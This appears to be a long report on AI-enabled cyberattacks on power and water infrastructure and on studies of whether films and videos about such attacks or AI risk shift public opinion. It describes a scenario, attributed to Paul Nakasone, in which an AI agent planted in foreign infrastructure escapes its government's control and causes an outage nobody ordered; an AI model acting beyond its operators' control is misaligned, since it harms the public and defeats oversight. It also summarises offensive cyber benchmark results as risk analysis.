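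Other tests found clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing that model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category. Its successor might do better. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Newer models have since beaten the faster trend. A threat model that relies on what AI can't do therefore needs a date and regular updates.

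AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. Many attackers would have to get around those safeguards or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. AISI found that in 2025 open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that this finding did not show whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

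### A company network and a grid

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional commercial research company, not a power company as its name suggests. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack: no person or AI was on duty to respond to an intruder, the goal was narrow, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the result can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

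Some real networks would be easier to enter, because many organisations don't follow good security practice. AISI did, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complained in November that businesses had for decades been "doing tech on the cheap", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Horne meant, among other things, that they keep using old systems and put off upgrades, which could make a power company an easier target than Zero Energy.

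However, getting into a power company's office network doesn't cut off anyone's power. The systems that run its machinery are usually separate, and protective devices disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. The US grid also belongs to thousands of companies with different equipment, so an attack that works at one may not work at another. A model succeeded in AISI's test when it gained control of part of the network, but the attackers in GovAI's scenario would have to keep the power off for a week while engineers across the country tried to restore it.

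Another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, is closer to a power station. It contains an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. Yellow reports that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 attempts. That is three times the success rate the Lloyd's attackers needed. The comparison makes the attackers look stronger than they are, because AISI's earlier simulations had no active defenders. Cooling Tower also doesn't measure recovery, which largely determines whether a blackout costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

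The NCSC has given different impressions of whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, said in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Six weeks later, the NCSC's annual report said that defenders, who own the systems and can monitor and change them, would keep the structural advantage if they invested enough. Both can be true if Chismon was describing the present and the report was describing what defenders could achieve. An analyst estimating the risk in 2028 has to choose between the two, but a film-maker rarely does because the story covers only a few days.

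NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster, more efficient and able to work at larger scale, but considers it unlikely to change their goals much. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. A criminal gang that wants a ransom would still have little reason to cause a national blackout, which would bring in no more money and would turn governments against it.

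Recent attacks fit this more ordinary picture. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that on 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but that none of them exploited a new kind of weakness. The agency still regards AISI's test as showing a serious change, and in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) it told organisations that progress in AI had altered the risks for all of them.

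### The attacks that former officials expect

In Axios' *The Big One*, published in February 2026, seven former senior officials and security experts described the AI-enabled attacks that worried them most. Several mentioned water and electricity. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, feared that AI would help enemies get into sensitive systems faster, turn off the power and delay its return. His scenario is the closest to GovAI's, because a delay in restoring power is what turns an ordinary blackout into a $100 billion one.

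Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected a narrower attack on a few targets or one industry, such as utilities, communications, health care or transport. He didn't think attackers would use up their best weapons on everything at once, which makes films in which phones, planes, power and banks all fail on the same afternoon less plausible. Michael Sulmeyer, who used to oversee cyber policy at the Pentagon, worried about hospitals. An attack on them could kill people even if the economic damage came nowhere near $100 billion, so a threshold based only on money would miss it.

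Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or in five. A blackout could be unprecedented without being very large. If an attack cut power to a million people for a day, it would be about 18 times worse than the 2015 attack in Ukraine and 700 times smaller than GovAI's scenario. Hayden could therefore easily be right even if no attack ever comes close to causing $100 billion in damage.

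The experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Axios compared this with *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a young hacker almost starts a nuclear war by mistake, rather than with Skynet. Paul Nakasone, who led US Cyber Command, imagined a government secretly breaking into the systems behind another country's food or water supply and using an AI agent there. If the government lost control of the agent, the agent could cause an outage the government never ordered. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that leaders who rely on AI both to carry out attacks and to detect them might trust its warnings enough to order a strike.

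Nakasone's story combines an AI-enabled attack with a loss of control. People break in on purpose, but the AI does the damage against their wishes. GovAI considered fear of retaliation the most important obstacle for powerful states, and Nakasone agreed that governments know the United States would retaliate, not necessarily only in cyberspace. In his story, that fear can't prevent the damage because nobody decided to cause it.

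An accidental attack would still be limited in scale, because the agent could reach only the systems its owners had already entered and would be unlikely to strike dozens of them in the right order by chance. The first outage would probably be much smaller than GovAI's. The greater danger might come from the response, if the country that lost its water or power mistook the accident for an act of war. To estimate that risk, an analyst would need to know how many systems foreign governments have already entered, how much freedom they give AI agents there, and how quickly they could convince an enemy that the attack was a mistake. Axios notes that hackers linked to the Chinese government have got into American infrastructure, but outsiders know very little else on these points.

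## Whether watching changes attitudes

Political scientists at the University of Haifa in Israel and their colleagues elsewhere have run several experiments to test whether watching an attack makes people more worried. The experiments used simulated news reports about attacks on railways, water systems and other infrastructure.

### Simulated news of an attack

In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,848 adults in the United States, the UK and Israel in October 2018 and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups watched a breaking-news report about an attack on a railway, and the fifth watched nothing. The clips looked professional and carried the logo of a well-known broadcaster, such as NBC News or Sky News. Participants learned only at the end that the story was invented.

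In the deadliest cyberattack report, unidentified hackers derail a train, killing seven passengers. In a milder one, they steal tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Two other reports describe the same losses but attribute them to a conventional attack. Participants then rated their anxiety, their anger, and their support for cyber or missile strikes against the attacker, all on scales from 1 to 6.

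| What people watched | Anxiety | Anger | Support for strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, seven dead | 3.29 | 2.21 | 3.26 |
| Cyberattack, money stolen | 2.96 | 1.82 | 3.02 |
| Conventional attack, seven dead | 3.40 | 2.38 | 3.42 |
| Conventional attack, money stolen | 3.11 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| Nothing | 2.35 | 1.36 | 3.33 |

Every report made people more anxious and angrier. The report on the deadly cyberattack raised average anxiety by nearly a point, and even the one on the theft raised it by 0.6. What each person watched was chosen at random, so the reports almost certainly caused the difference. But because the comparison group watched nothing, the study can't rule out that an equally grim report about a factory fire would have upset people just as much.

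Support for striking back followed a different pattern. It was higher after the deadly cyberattack than after the theft, and Shandler and colleagues concluded that cyberattacks produce strong demands for retaliation only when they kill. However, people who had watched nothing were about as willing to strike back as those who had watched the train derail. They had to imagine an attack to answer the question, and the researchers suspected that they had imagined something worse. A follow-up with 737 people supported this explanation: the comparison group did tend to picture an attack with many deaths.

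A film can make a danger look smaller. Someone who hears "cyberattack on the country" may already be imagining something like *American Blackout*, so a report of seven deaths comes as a relief. To measure a film's effect on support for a policy, a researcher has to make sure that people who saw the film and people who didn't are answering a question about the same event.

Shandler and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of anger from the cyberattack reports' other effects. They estimated that the reports raised support for missile strikes by 0.10 points by making people angry, but lowered it by 0.41 points in other ways, for a net fall of 0.31. The estimate for anger is less certain than the main results because the researchers could assign people to a video but not to a level of anger, and people who anger easily may also favour strikes for other reasons.

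The American results show most clearly that feelings can change without policy views changing much. Anxiety rose by 1.2 points among Americans who watched the deadly cyberattack, compared with 0.9 in the UK and 0.7 in Israel, and anger also rose most in the US. But Americans' support for strikes hardly depended on what they had watched.

Even viewers' feelings are hard to measure. In *A cyberterrorism effect?*, Backhaus, Gross and colleagues (2020) showed people made-up news reports of major cyberattacks on water systems. These viewers reported more stress and anger than other participants, whether or not the attack killed anyone, but their levels of the stress hormone cortisol were no different. The stress may have been too mild to affect cortisol. Some people may also have reported the feelings that such news seemed to call for.

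### From alarm to support for a policy

Cyberattacks are closer than missile strikes to what most campaigners for AI rules have in mind. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021) showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Exposure to the attacks increased support for strict cybersecurity rules, apparently by making people feel more threatened. People who saw deadly attacks leaned towards requiring the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw attacks without deaths leaned towards more oversight.

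Among the experiments with infrastructure attacks, this one gives the best reason to think that a film could build support for prevention. But the rules in the study concerned cybersecurity, and some would limit privacy and civil liberties. Israelis' support for closer oversight of computer networks doesn't show how they think companies should test AI models.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether news of attacks raises support for surveillance. In *Experimenting with Threat*, Snider, Hefetz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with news reports in the UK and found that only deadly attacks raised support. In *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments in the United States, the UK and Israel, and found that neither the number of deaths nor the method of attack made a difference. Support instead varied by country.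 Israelis were more favourable to surveillance of every kind, the British were keen on CCTV cameras, and Americans were wary of most surveillance. Keren Snider and Daphna Canetti worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the different results. The effect of deaths may be small enough to appear in some samples and not in others.

Research using virtual reality, a more immersive medium, has not settled whether watching an attack changes attitudes. In *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, published in October 2025, Snider, Cohen and colleagues used it to place people inside a deadly attack on an Israeli railway. They assigned 59 people to a cyberattack, 59 to a bombing and 45 to a comparison group. Support for broad surveillance was high after both kinds of attack among people who saw a serious threat to the nation, while the views of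 those who saw little threat depended on which attack they had experienced.

With groups of 59 and 45, a simple comparison of percentages has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. As with anger in the railway experiment, the researchers could not assign people to feel threatened. Some of those who felt threatened may have already wanted more surveillance before the experiment.

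Dor, Shandler and colleagues happened to survey a panel of people just before a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and surveyed them again just after it. *Fear over facts* reports that perceptions of threat rose significantly among people who had already thought cyberattacks were dangerous. The researchers attributed this to motivated reasoning, the habit of fitting new events to existing beliefs. If viewers respond to films the same way, a film about hackers would mostly increase worry among people who were already worried. Similarly, in Young and Carpenter's survey, thinking about science fiction affected only the keenest fans.

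### What viewers of *American Blackout* tweeted

In *The Cyber-Doom Effect*, an observational study, Lawson, Yeo and colleagues (2016) examined reactions to *American Blackout*, a broadcast film about an attack on the power grid. They collected 16,501 tweets with the film's hashtag from the night of its first broadcast in October 2013 and about twelve hours afterwards. Two people read a random tenth (1,649) and recorded whether each tweet treated such an attack as likely, as severe, or as something people could do anything about.

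About 36% of the tweets suggested that the writer might face such an attack, and 26% that it would be severe. Only 20% mentioned any response to it. Fewer than 1% addressed the writer's own ability to respond or cope, and none mentioned anything individuals could do to prevent an attack. About 16% were fatalistic or avoided the subject, including tweets from people who doubted they would survive. Fatalism was more common in tweets that treated the threat as severe.

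Lawson and colleagues concluded that extreme fear without a clear and workable response is counterproductive, much as fear-appeal theory predicts. The film offers little hope. Its government can't cope and must ask the United Nations for help. The characters who do best are "preppers", who have stockpiled food and weapons in the mountains. During the broadcast, an advertisement for the channel's series *Doomsday Preppers* kept appearing in the corner of the screen. About 7.5% of the tweets mentioned personal reactions, typically a plan to become a prepper, while 5% mentioned prevention by government, such as drills for the power grid.

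Viewers could find practical advice elsewhere. Three days before the broadcast, National Geographic Channel (2013) announced that it was offering preparedness tips with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several other organisations. We can't tell from the tweets whether people who read the tips felt less helpless.

The tweets are weak evidence that the film did harm. About 84% of them contained no fatalism, and the study had no comparison group, such as tweets about a film on earthquakes. People who tweet during a broadcast are not typical viewers, and they often joke. Few tweets discussed the threat, which the researchers took as a possible sign that viewers didn't believe in it, but people limited to 140 characters may just have preferred to talk about the people in the film.

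The tweet counts also have problems. About 70% of the tweets were copies of other people's tweets, so one popular joke could be counted many times, and the statistical tests treated every copy as a separate opinion. The published percentages are inconsistent. If 36% of tweets mentioned likelihood, 26% mentioned severity and 21% mentioned both, then about 59% mentioned neither, but the paper gives 49%. Its figure of 86 million households is the number that could receive the channel, not the number that watched.

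A much larger body of research also counts against the claim that fear backfires. Dolores Albarracín, whose team pooled the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, said in PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which they backfire. The tweets about *American Blackout* suggest only that the film failed to move people, not that it backfired. The study of these tweets is more useful for showing that the lesson some viewers took from the film was to buy water.

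### Before and after: news about AI

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, tested seven news items about AI on 350 Americans, with 50 people for each item. The items included a CNN item in which Stuart Russell argued for pausing AI experiments and a *Time* article that called for shutting AI development down. Their subject was human extinction through AI rather than attacks on infrastructure.

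The group used a pre-post design, asking participants the same questions before and after they saw an item. Participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Depending on the item, average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points and the average risk estimate by 4 to 11 percentage points. About 30% to 52% of participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list.

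The question asks people to list events that might wipe out humanity and doesn't mention AI, so their answers before watching measure awareness in the ordinary sense. Their answers afterwards mostly measure memory over a few minutes, because people who have just watched an item about AI wiping out humanity can list AI without having been persuaded, as long as they paid attention.

In December 2022, about 7% of participants named AI unprompted, before seeing any of the study's material. In April 2023, 12% of a different group did. The Existential Risk Observatory thought news coverage of ChatGPT might explain the rise.

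The group also suggested that trusted outlets had more effect, since the item from *The Economist* ranked highest and two from Fox News ranked lowest. The gap between the best and worst of the seven results was about 22 points, with a margin of error of 19 points because only 50 people saw each item. The items also differed in content. One of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, which is less alarming than AI going rogue.

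### Why the change can look too large

People who answer a question about AI, watch a video about its dangers and then answer the same question again can easily guess what result the researchers hope for. Many people like to be helpful, and others feel that repeating their first answer would make them look as if they hadn't listened. Psychologists call cues that suggest a study's purpose demand characteristics. These cues can raise the level of concern people report after the video even if it changed nobody's mind.

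The questions can also have an effect of their own. Few people have ever estimated the chance of human extinction, and a person asked to do so may settle on a different number ten minutes later after thinking about it. A comparison group that answers the questions twice but sees something unrelated reveals how large this effect is:

effect of the film = change among its viewers − change in the comparison group

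Suppose average concern rises from 5.0 to 6.5 among people who watch a film about an AI attack, and from 5.0 to 5.4 among people who watch a film about gardening. The attack film's effect is then 1.5 − 0.4, or 1.1 points, rather than the 1.5 that a study without the gardening group would report.

Even 1.1 may be too high, because people who have just watched a film about gardening have little reason to guess that the study is about AI. Showing the comparison group a calm film about AI in medicine would partly solve this. Researchers can also place the AI question among questions about other risks, or skip the first round of questions and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar, as Shandler and colleagues did.

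People who choose to watch a film about AI are probably more open to its message than people who wouldn't. The measured change may be accurate for them but much too large for the public. If viewers who dislike the film leave before the second questionnaire, the average change will look even larger.

### An evening at Harvard

Both problems affect a study of a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares later published the results of an anonymous poll in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

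Before and after an hour's conversation, people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

The median jumped because people chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range. The median is the middle answer, the 45th of 89, so it can jump from 50% to 70% when only a few people move up one range. The average is the better guide here, and it suggests a shift of about six points.

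| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers shifted most. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, both in the opposite direction from the newcomers. This pattern is plausible, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again, but the number of experts is small. Newcomers may also be more inclined to give the answer they think is expected at such an event.

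The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on the book, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both before and after, and another 40 answered only beforehand. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and possible social pressure. Self-selection can also shrink a measured effect, because people who arrive convinced have less room to shift. The newcomers' results suggest that a less informed audience might have shifted further, though such an audience might not have come.

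### Fear, hope and a comparison group

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control, and the fourth served as a comparison. One article focused on the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

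The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. After reading it, 9% rated the danger of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence as "extremely high", compared with 2% in the comparison group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people out of 300, compared with 6. The article also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" by two-thirds.

The results were different for support for regulation, which Johanna measured by asking whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the US government approves medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the fourth group. The hopeful article raised it most, although the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. Its readers found it more credible and were more inclined to think that regulation would work. People who felt more fear were also more supportive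 of regulation, and the frightening article most increased support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development.

These results suggest that film-makers have to decide which response they want from viewers. Fear seems to be enough to make people rate a danger more highly or want it stopped at once, but to support a new regulator, they also have to believe that it would achieve something. This is stronger evidence for the theory of fear appeals than the tweets about *American Blackout*, because a comparison group shows what people thought without the message.

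Johanna acknowledges that the study tested too many things without firm predictions, so a few of the results are probably flukes, and calls the choice of statistical methods "a bit of a mess". The study also used only one article for each tone. The hopeful article contained different facts from the frightening one, including what people were doing about the problem, so the difference in results could have come from the information rather than the tone. But the experiment did include a comparison group that read nothing about AI, which Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of messages lacked.

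### Dystopian fiction

*It's the End of the World and They Know It*, by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, describes experiments with fiction about tyranny rather than AI. Jones and Paris randomly assigned some Americans to see material from *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a cruel government. These participants were about eight percentage points more likely than people who saw no such story to say that radical acts such as violent protest could be justified. Their trust in government did not fall.

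The violence on screen might have produced that result by itself, so Jones and Paris also compared dystopian fiction with violent scenes from an ordinary action film. The dystopian story still had more effect. This is a stronger comparison than showing people nothing, and it suggests that the plot matters as well as the excitement. People seem to have picked up the idea that rebellion against an unjust government can be right, without concluding that their own government was unjust. But saying that violence can be justified is very different from taking part in it, and the researchers measured only what people said.

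### A short film about an infrastructure attack

The emotional reaction is the finding most likely to carry over to films. It appeared in three countries after reports only a few minutes long, and because participants were randomly assigned, it can't be explained by nervous people choosing to watch. The size of the reaction will probably differ, because participants thought a train had really derailed, while people watching a thriller know the blackout is invented. Knowing that a story was invented made little difference to the beliefs of Green and Brock's readers, but it may matter more for anxiety. The size may also differ because a longer film has time to make viewers care about its characters, which a news report does not.

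It is much less clear whether such a film would raise support for rules on AI. Participants in the infrastructure experiments saw attacks by hackers or bombers, and answered questions about missiles, surveillance and cybersecurity. Participants in the Oxford experiment were asked about regulating AI, but they read about a catastrophe blamed on AI in general terms rather than watching a blackout. A film about criminals who use AI to black out a city might alarm viewers about the criminals without making them support rules on the companies that build the models.

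Estimates of the chance of extinction are unsuitable for measuring the effect of these films. A viewer can become convinced that hackers will use AI to cut off the water next year without thinking AI any more likely to kill everyone. A researcher who asked only about extinction would wrongly conclude that the film had not changed the viewer's attitude.

Research findings differ on which viewers would change most. At Harvard, newcomers changed most, while after the hospital attack, people who were already worried did. These findings could both be right, because people can know little about a danger and still worry about it. The Harvard newcomers arrived with much the same estimates of the risk as everyone else. A film about a blackout might most affect someone who worries about power cuts and hackers but has never heard that AI can break into a network without human help.

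The number of deaths in a film could also affect which policies viewers support. Deaths raised support for retaliation in the railway experiment and for surveillance in the British experiments, but the three-country study of surveillance found no such effect. A campaigner who wants companies to test their models should therefore also ask test audiences whether they support missile strikes and surveillance. If support for all three rises together, the film may help a government justify reading people's messages more than it helps one justify inspecting AI companies.

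## Whether the effect lasts and shows in public opinion

In most of the experiments on filmed attacks and AI warnings, researchers questioned people within minutes of showing them the material. Campaigners need to change the views of enough people for politicians to notice, and the change has to last until a legislature votes. The best-studied precedents are two American disaster films, *The Day After* (1983) and *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), because researchers surveyed the public before and after each came out.

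### *The Day After*

The television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear war and its aftermath, on 20 November 1983. More than 80 million Americans watched it, about a third of the population, so it should have moved national opinion if any single film could.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups for changes in behaviour. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or weapons, and no new antinuclear movement followed, although many people had expected it to turn the public against the arms race. The one surprise was that Americans rallied behind President Reagan.

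Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects than polls had suggested, because the pollsters had concentrated on attitudes to government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. The film and the controversy around it substantially affected the salience of nuclear war, how people felt about it and how likely they thought it was. People also became more pessimistic about surviving such a war, and less keen to survive it.

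Both findings can be right. Someone horrified by the film could conclude that the United States needed fewer missiles, or that it needed more to deter an attack. A blackout film could likewise make people rank AI attacks higher among their worries while leaving them as divided as before about what the government should do.

After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war but were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched it. Fear-appeal theory would predict less action from people who feel less able to help. The intentions may not have led to much action, since Crossen and colleagues looked at people's behavior and found no new antinuclear movement.

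Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak thought the publicity had reached them anyway. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers understates a famous film's effect. But other news could have affected both groups. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in Geneva on nuclear missiles in Europe.

Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, notes that Americans' fear of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* appeared, so the longer trend does not suggest that the film created the fear. Public fear may instead have encouraged ABC to show the film. Surveys taken months apart could still have missed a rise in fear that lasted a few weeks.

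### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and abruptly brings on a new ice age. A giant wave floods Manhattan and tornadoes hit Los Angeles. The film has no attacker, but like a blackout film, it shows a whole country losing things people take for granted.

The climate-opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz treated the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* as a natural experiment. He used three national surveys, one a week before the release, one three weeks after it and one four months later to look for lasting effects. Among people who had seen the film, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could stop the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age, as it does in the plot.

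After Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences, viewers were still more concerned about the climate than non-viewers. But people who already cared more about the climate may have been more likely to see the film. Leiserowitz's account also doesn't include results from the four-month survey, so the figures show a difference soon after the film's release but not whether it lasted.

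*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz's original article, reports that both viewers and non-viewers were highly concerned about global warming, but that fewer of them actively worried about it. Leiserowitz used this to explain why Americans expressed great concern in polls but gave the issue low priority, even among environmental problems. A film that raised concern further would therefore not necessarily have made the issue a higher priority.

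A film's direct effect on national opinion depends on how many people see it:

national change = share of the population who watched × average change among viewers

A film can affect its audience without the effect showing up in national polls. About 10% of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, so even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap in concern, national concern would have risen by only 1.1 percentage points (0.10 × 11). Pollsters would probably have missed that rise, because two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only a change of about four points or more at that level of concern. The second survey included extra viewers for this reason.

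A film's effect through news coverage could be larger than its direct effect on viewers. A Big Think column argues that political films mostly attract people who already agree with them, and that their main influence comes from news coverage. *The Day After Tomorrow* generated far more coverage of global warming than a report by the United Nations' climate panel had. Some of that coverage would have reached people who did not see the film.

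Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart measured this wider interest by collecting visitor numbers for six websites about global warming. Traffic was higher for about a month, from ten days before the film's release to 19 days after it. Two organisations that launched their websites on the day of the release missed the first week of this increase.

### What remains after a few months

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Only 5% had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, so this audience was less committed than most. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 61% of viewers gave the same answer both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned.

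The same viewers thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes after the film than before it. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) questioned 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities and also found that climate change seemed less probable to viewers after the film, though they were more willing to act or to demand political action. Some of the people in Norwich complained that they could not tell the science from Hollywood's inventions. A film in which AI shuts down every power station in an afternoon could likewise leave its audience more worried about AI attacks but less inclined to expect one.

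A month later, Lowe and colleagues invited viewers to discuss the film, and 11 came. Many admitted that everyday matters had soon replaced their concern, and one said, "The feelings fade." With only 11 volunteers, we can't tell how common this was among viewers.

*Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) provides better evidence. It followed viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a film in which an old man in the ruined world of 2055 watches footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves. Howell questioned 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later.

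| Answer | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about climate change | 81.7% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Motivated to do something about it | 90.2% | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Believed they could help to stop it getting worse | 85.7% | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Thought it worth lobbying politicians | 89.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |

The film made people feel more motivated and more capable, but both feelings returned to roughly their starting levels within about three months. Faith in lobbying ended up lower than before. Howell attributes this to a scandal over British members of parliament's expenses, which broke in the meantime. If so, a real event outweighed the film's effect.

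Many of these viewers were already at the top of the scale used to measure concern, so their answers could not rise much. More than 60% had given money to a climate campaign in the previous year. Their answers on the scale hardly changed, but when Howell asked directly whether the film had increased their concern, 83% said it had. Howell warned that sympathetic viewers may have wanted to give the film credit.

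Some of the film's effects on behaviour lasted longer than its effects on feelings. At the follow-up, 28% said the film had led them to try harder to raise awareness among people they knew, 12% said it had led them to write to a politician, and 22% had decided to cut down on holiday flights for the long term. Howell relied on self-reports and had no comparison group of similar people who had seen something else. Still, motivation that fades within months can last long enough for a viewer to write a letter. A film about AI attacks may have most of its effect in the first few days, if its makers give viewers something to do.

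### Counting the minutes people watch

The makers of AI videos usually know how long people watched and very little about what they thought afterwards. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a way to compare such videos, so that donors could see what their money buys. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

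Multiplying views, length and the share watched gives the total minutes that people spent watching. The other three factors are judgments:

- **Audience** is 1 for an average human being, and higher for people with more influence or resources. Abramovitch and Chen expect most values to be between 1 and 10, but would go as high as a billion for a video watched only by the US president.
- **Fidelity** measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety.
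- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1, and records how close the message is to the one the donor wants people to hear.

The video about *AI 2027* from 80,000 Hours can serve as an example. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watching, or 84 million minutes. It cost about $160,000, including staff time. Suppose a donor rates the audience at 2, the fidelity at 0.5 and the alignment at 0.8. The total is then

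84 million × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 67 million

or about 420 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A second donor who dislikes the message and rates its alignment at 0.2 would get 105 per dollar from exactly the same viewing.

Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch would produce 10 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about eight. YouTube is evidently a cheap way to get attention. The results for particular channels are less certain because some rest on estimated viewing figures. One creator replied that their short videos should have scored 389 per dollar, not the 18 that Abramovitch and Chen had listed.

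The more basic problem is that the unit measures how long people watch, not whether they change their minds. None of the six factors records what a viewer believed before or after. A person who already fears AI and watches the whole video adds more minutes than a sceptic who is persuaded in the first five minutes and switches off. Abramovitch and Chen also count a viewer's hundredth minute as much as the first, although somebody new to the subject probably learns more at the start. Abramovitch has replied that long videos are more likely than short ones to make people act. That may be true, but if so, it would be better to count those actions than the minutes watched.

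*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* proposes measuring a video's impact by counting how often viewers take the step it asks for. In May 2025 the channel Siliconversations released a video devoted to getting people to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but apparently produced far fewer emails. Ranking the two by minutes watched could easily put the collaboration first.

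Emails are a limited measure too, because they show that people acted but not that the video changed their minds. The people who wrote may have been worried for years and only needed a link. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* also acknowledges that a video might start somebody on a career change that takes years, which an email count would miss.

### How far the videos reach

80,000 Hours expected its *AI 2027* video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. The average viewer watched 29% of it, or around ten minutes, and about 197,000 people subscribed to the channel. But 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who is watching or whether the video changes what they do. Its staff think an hour of viewing could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

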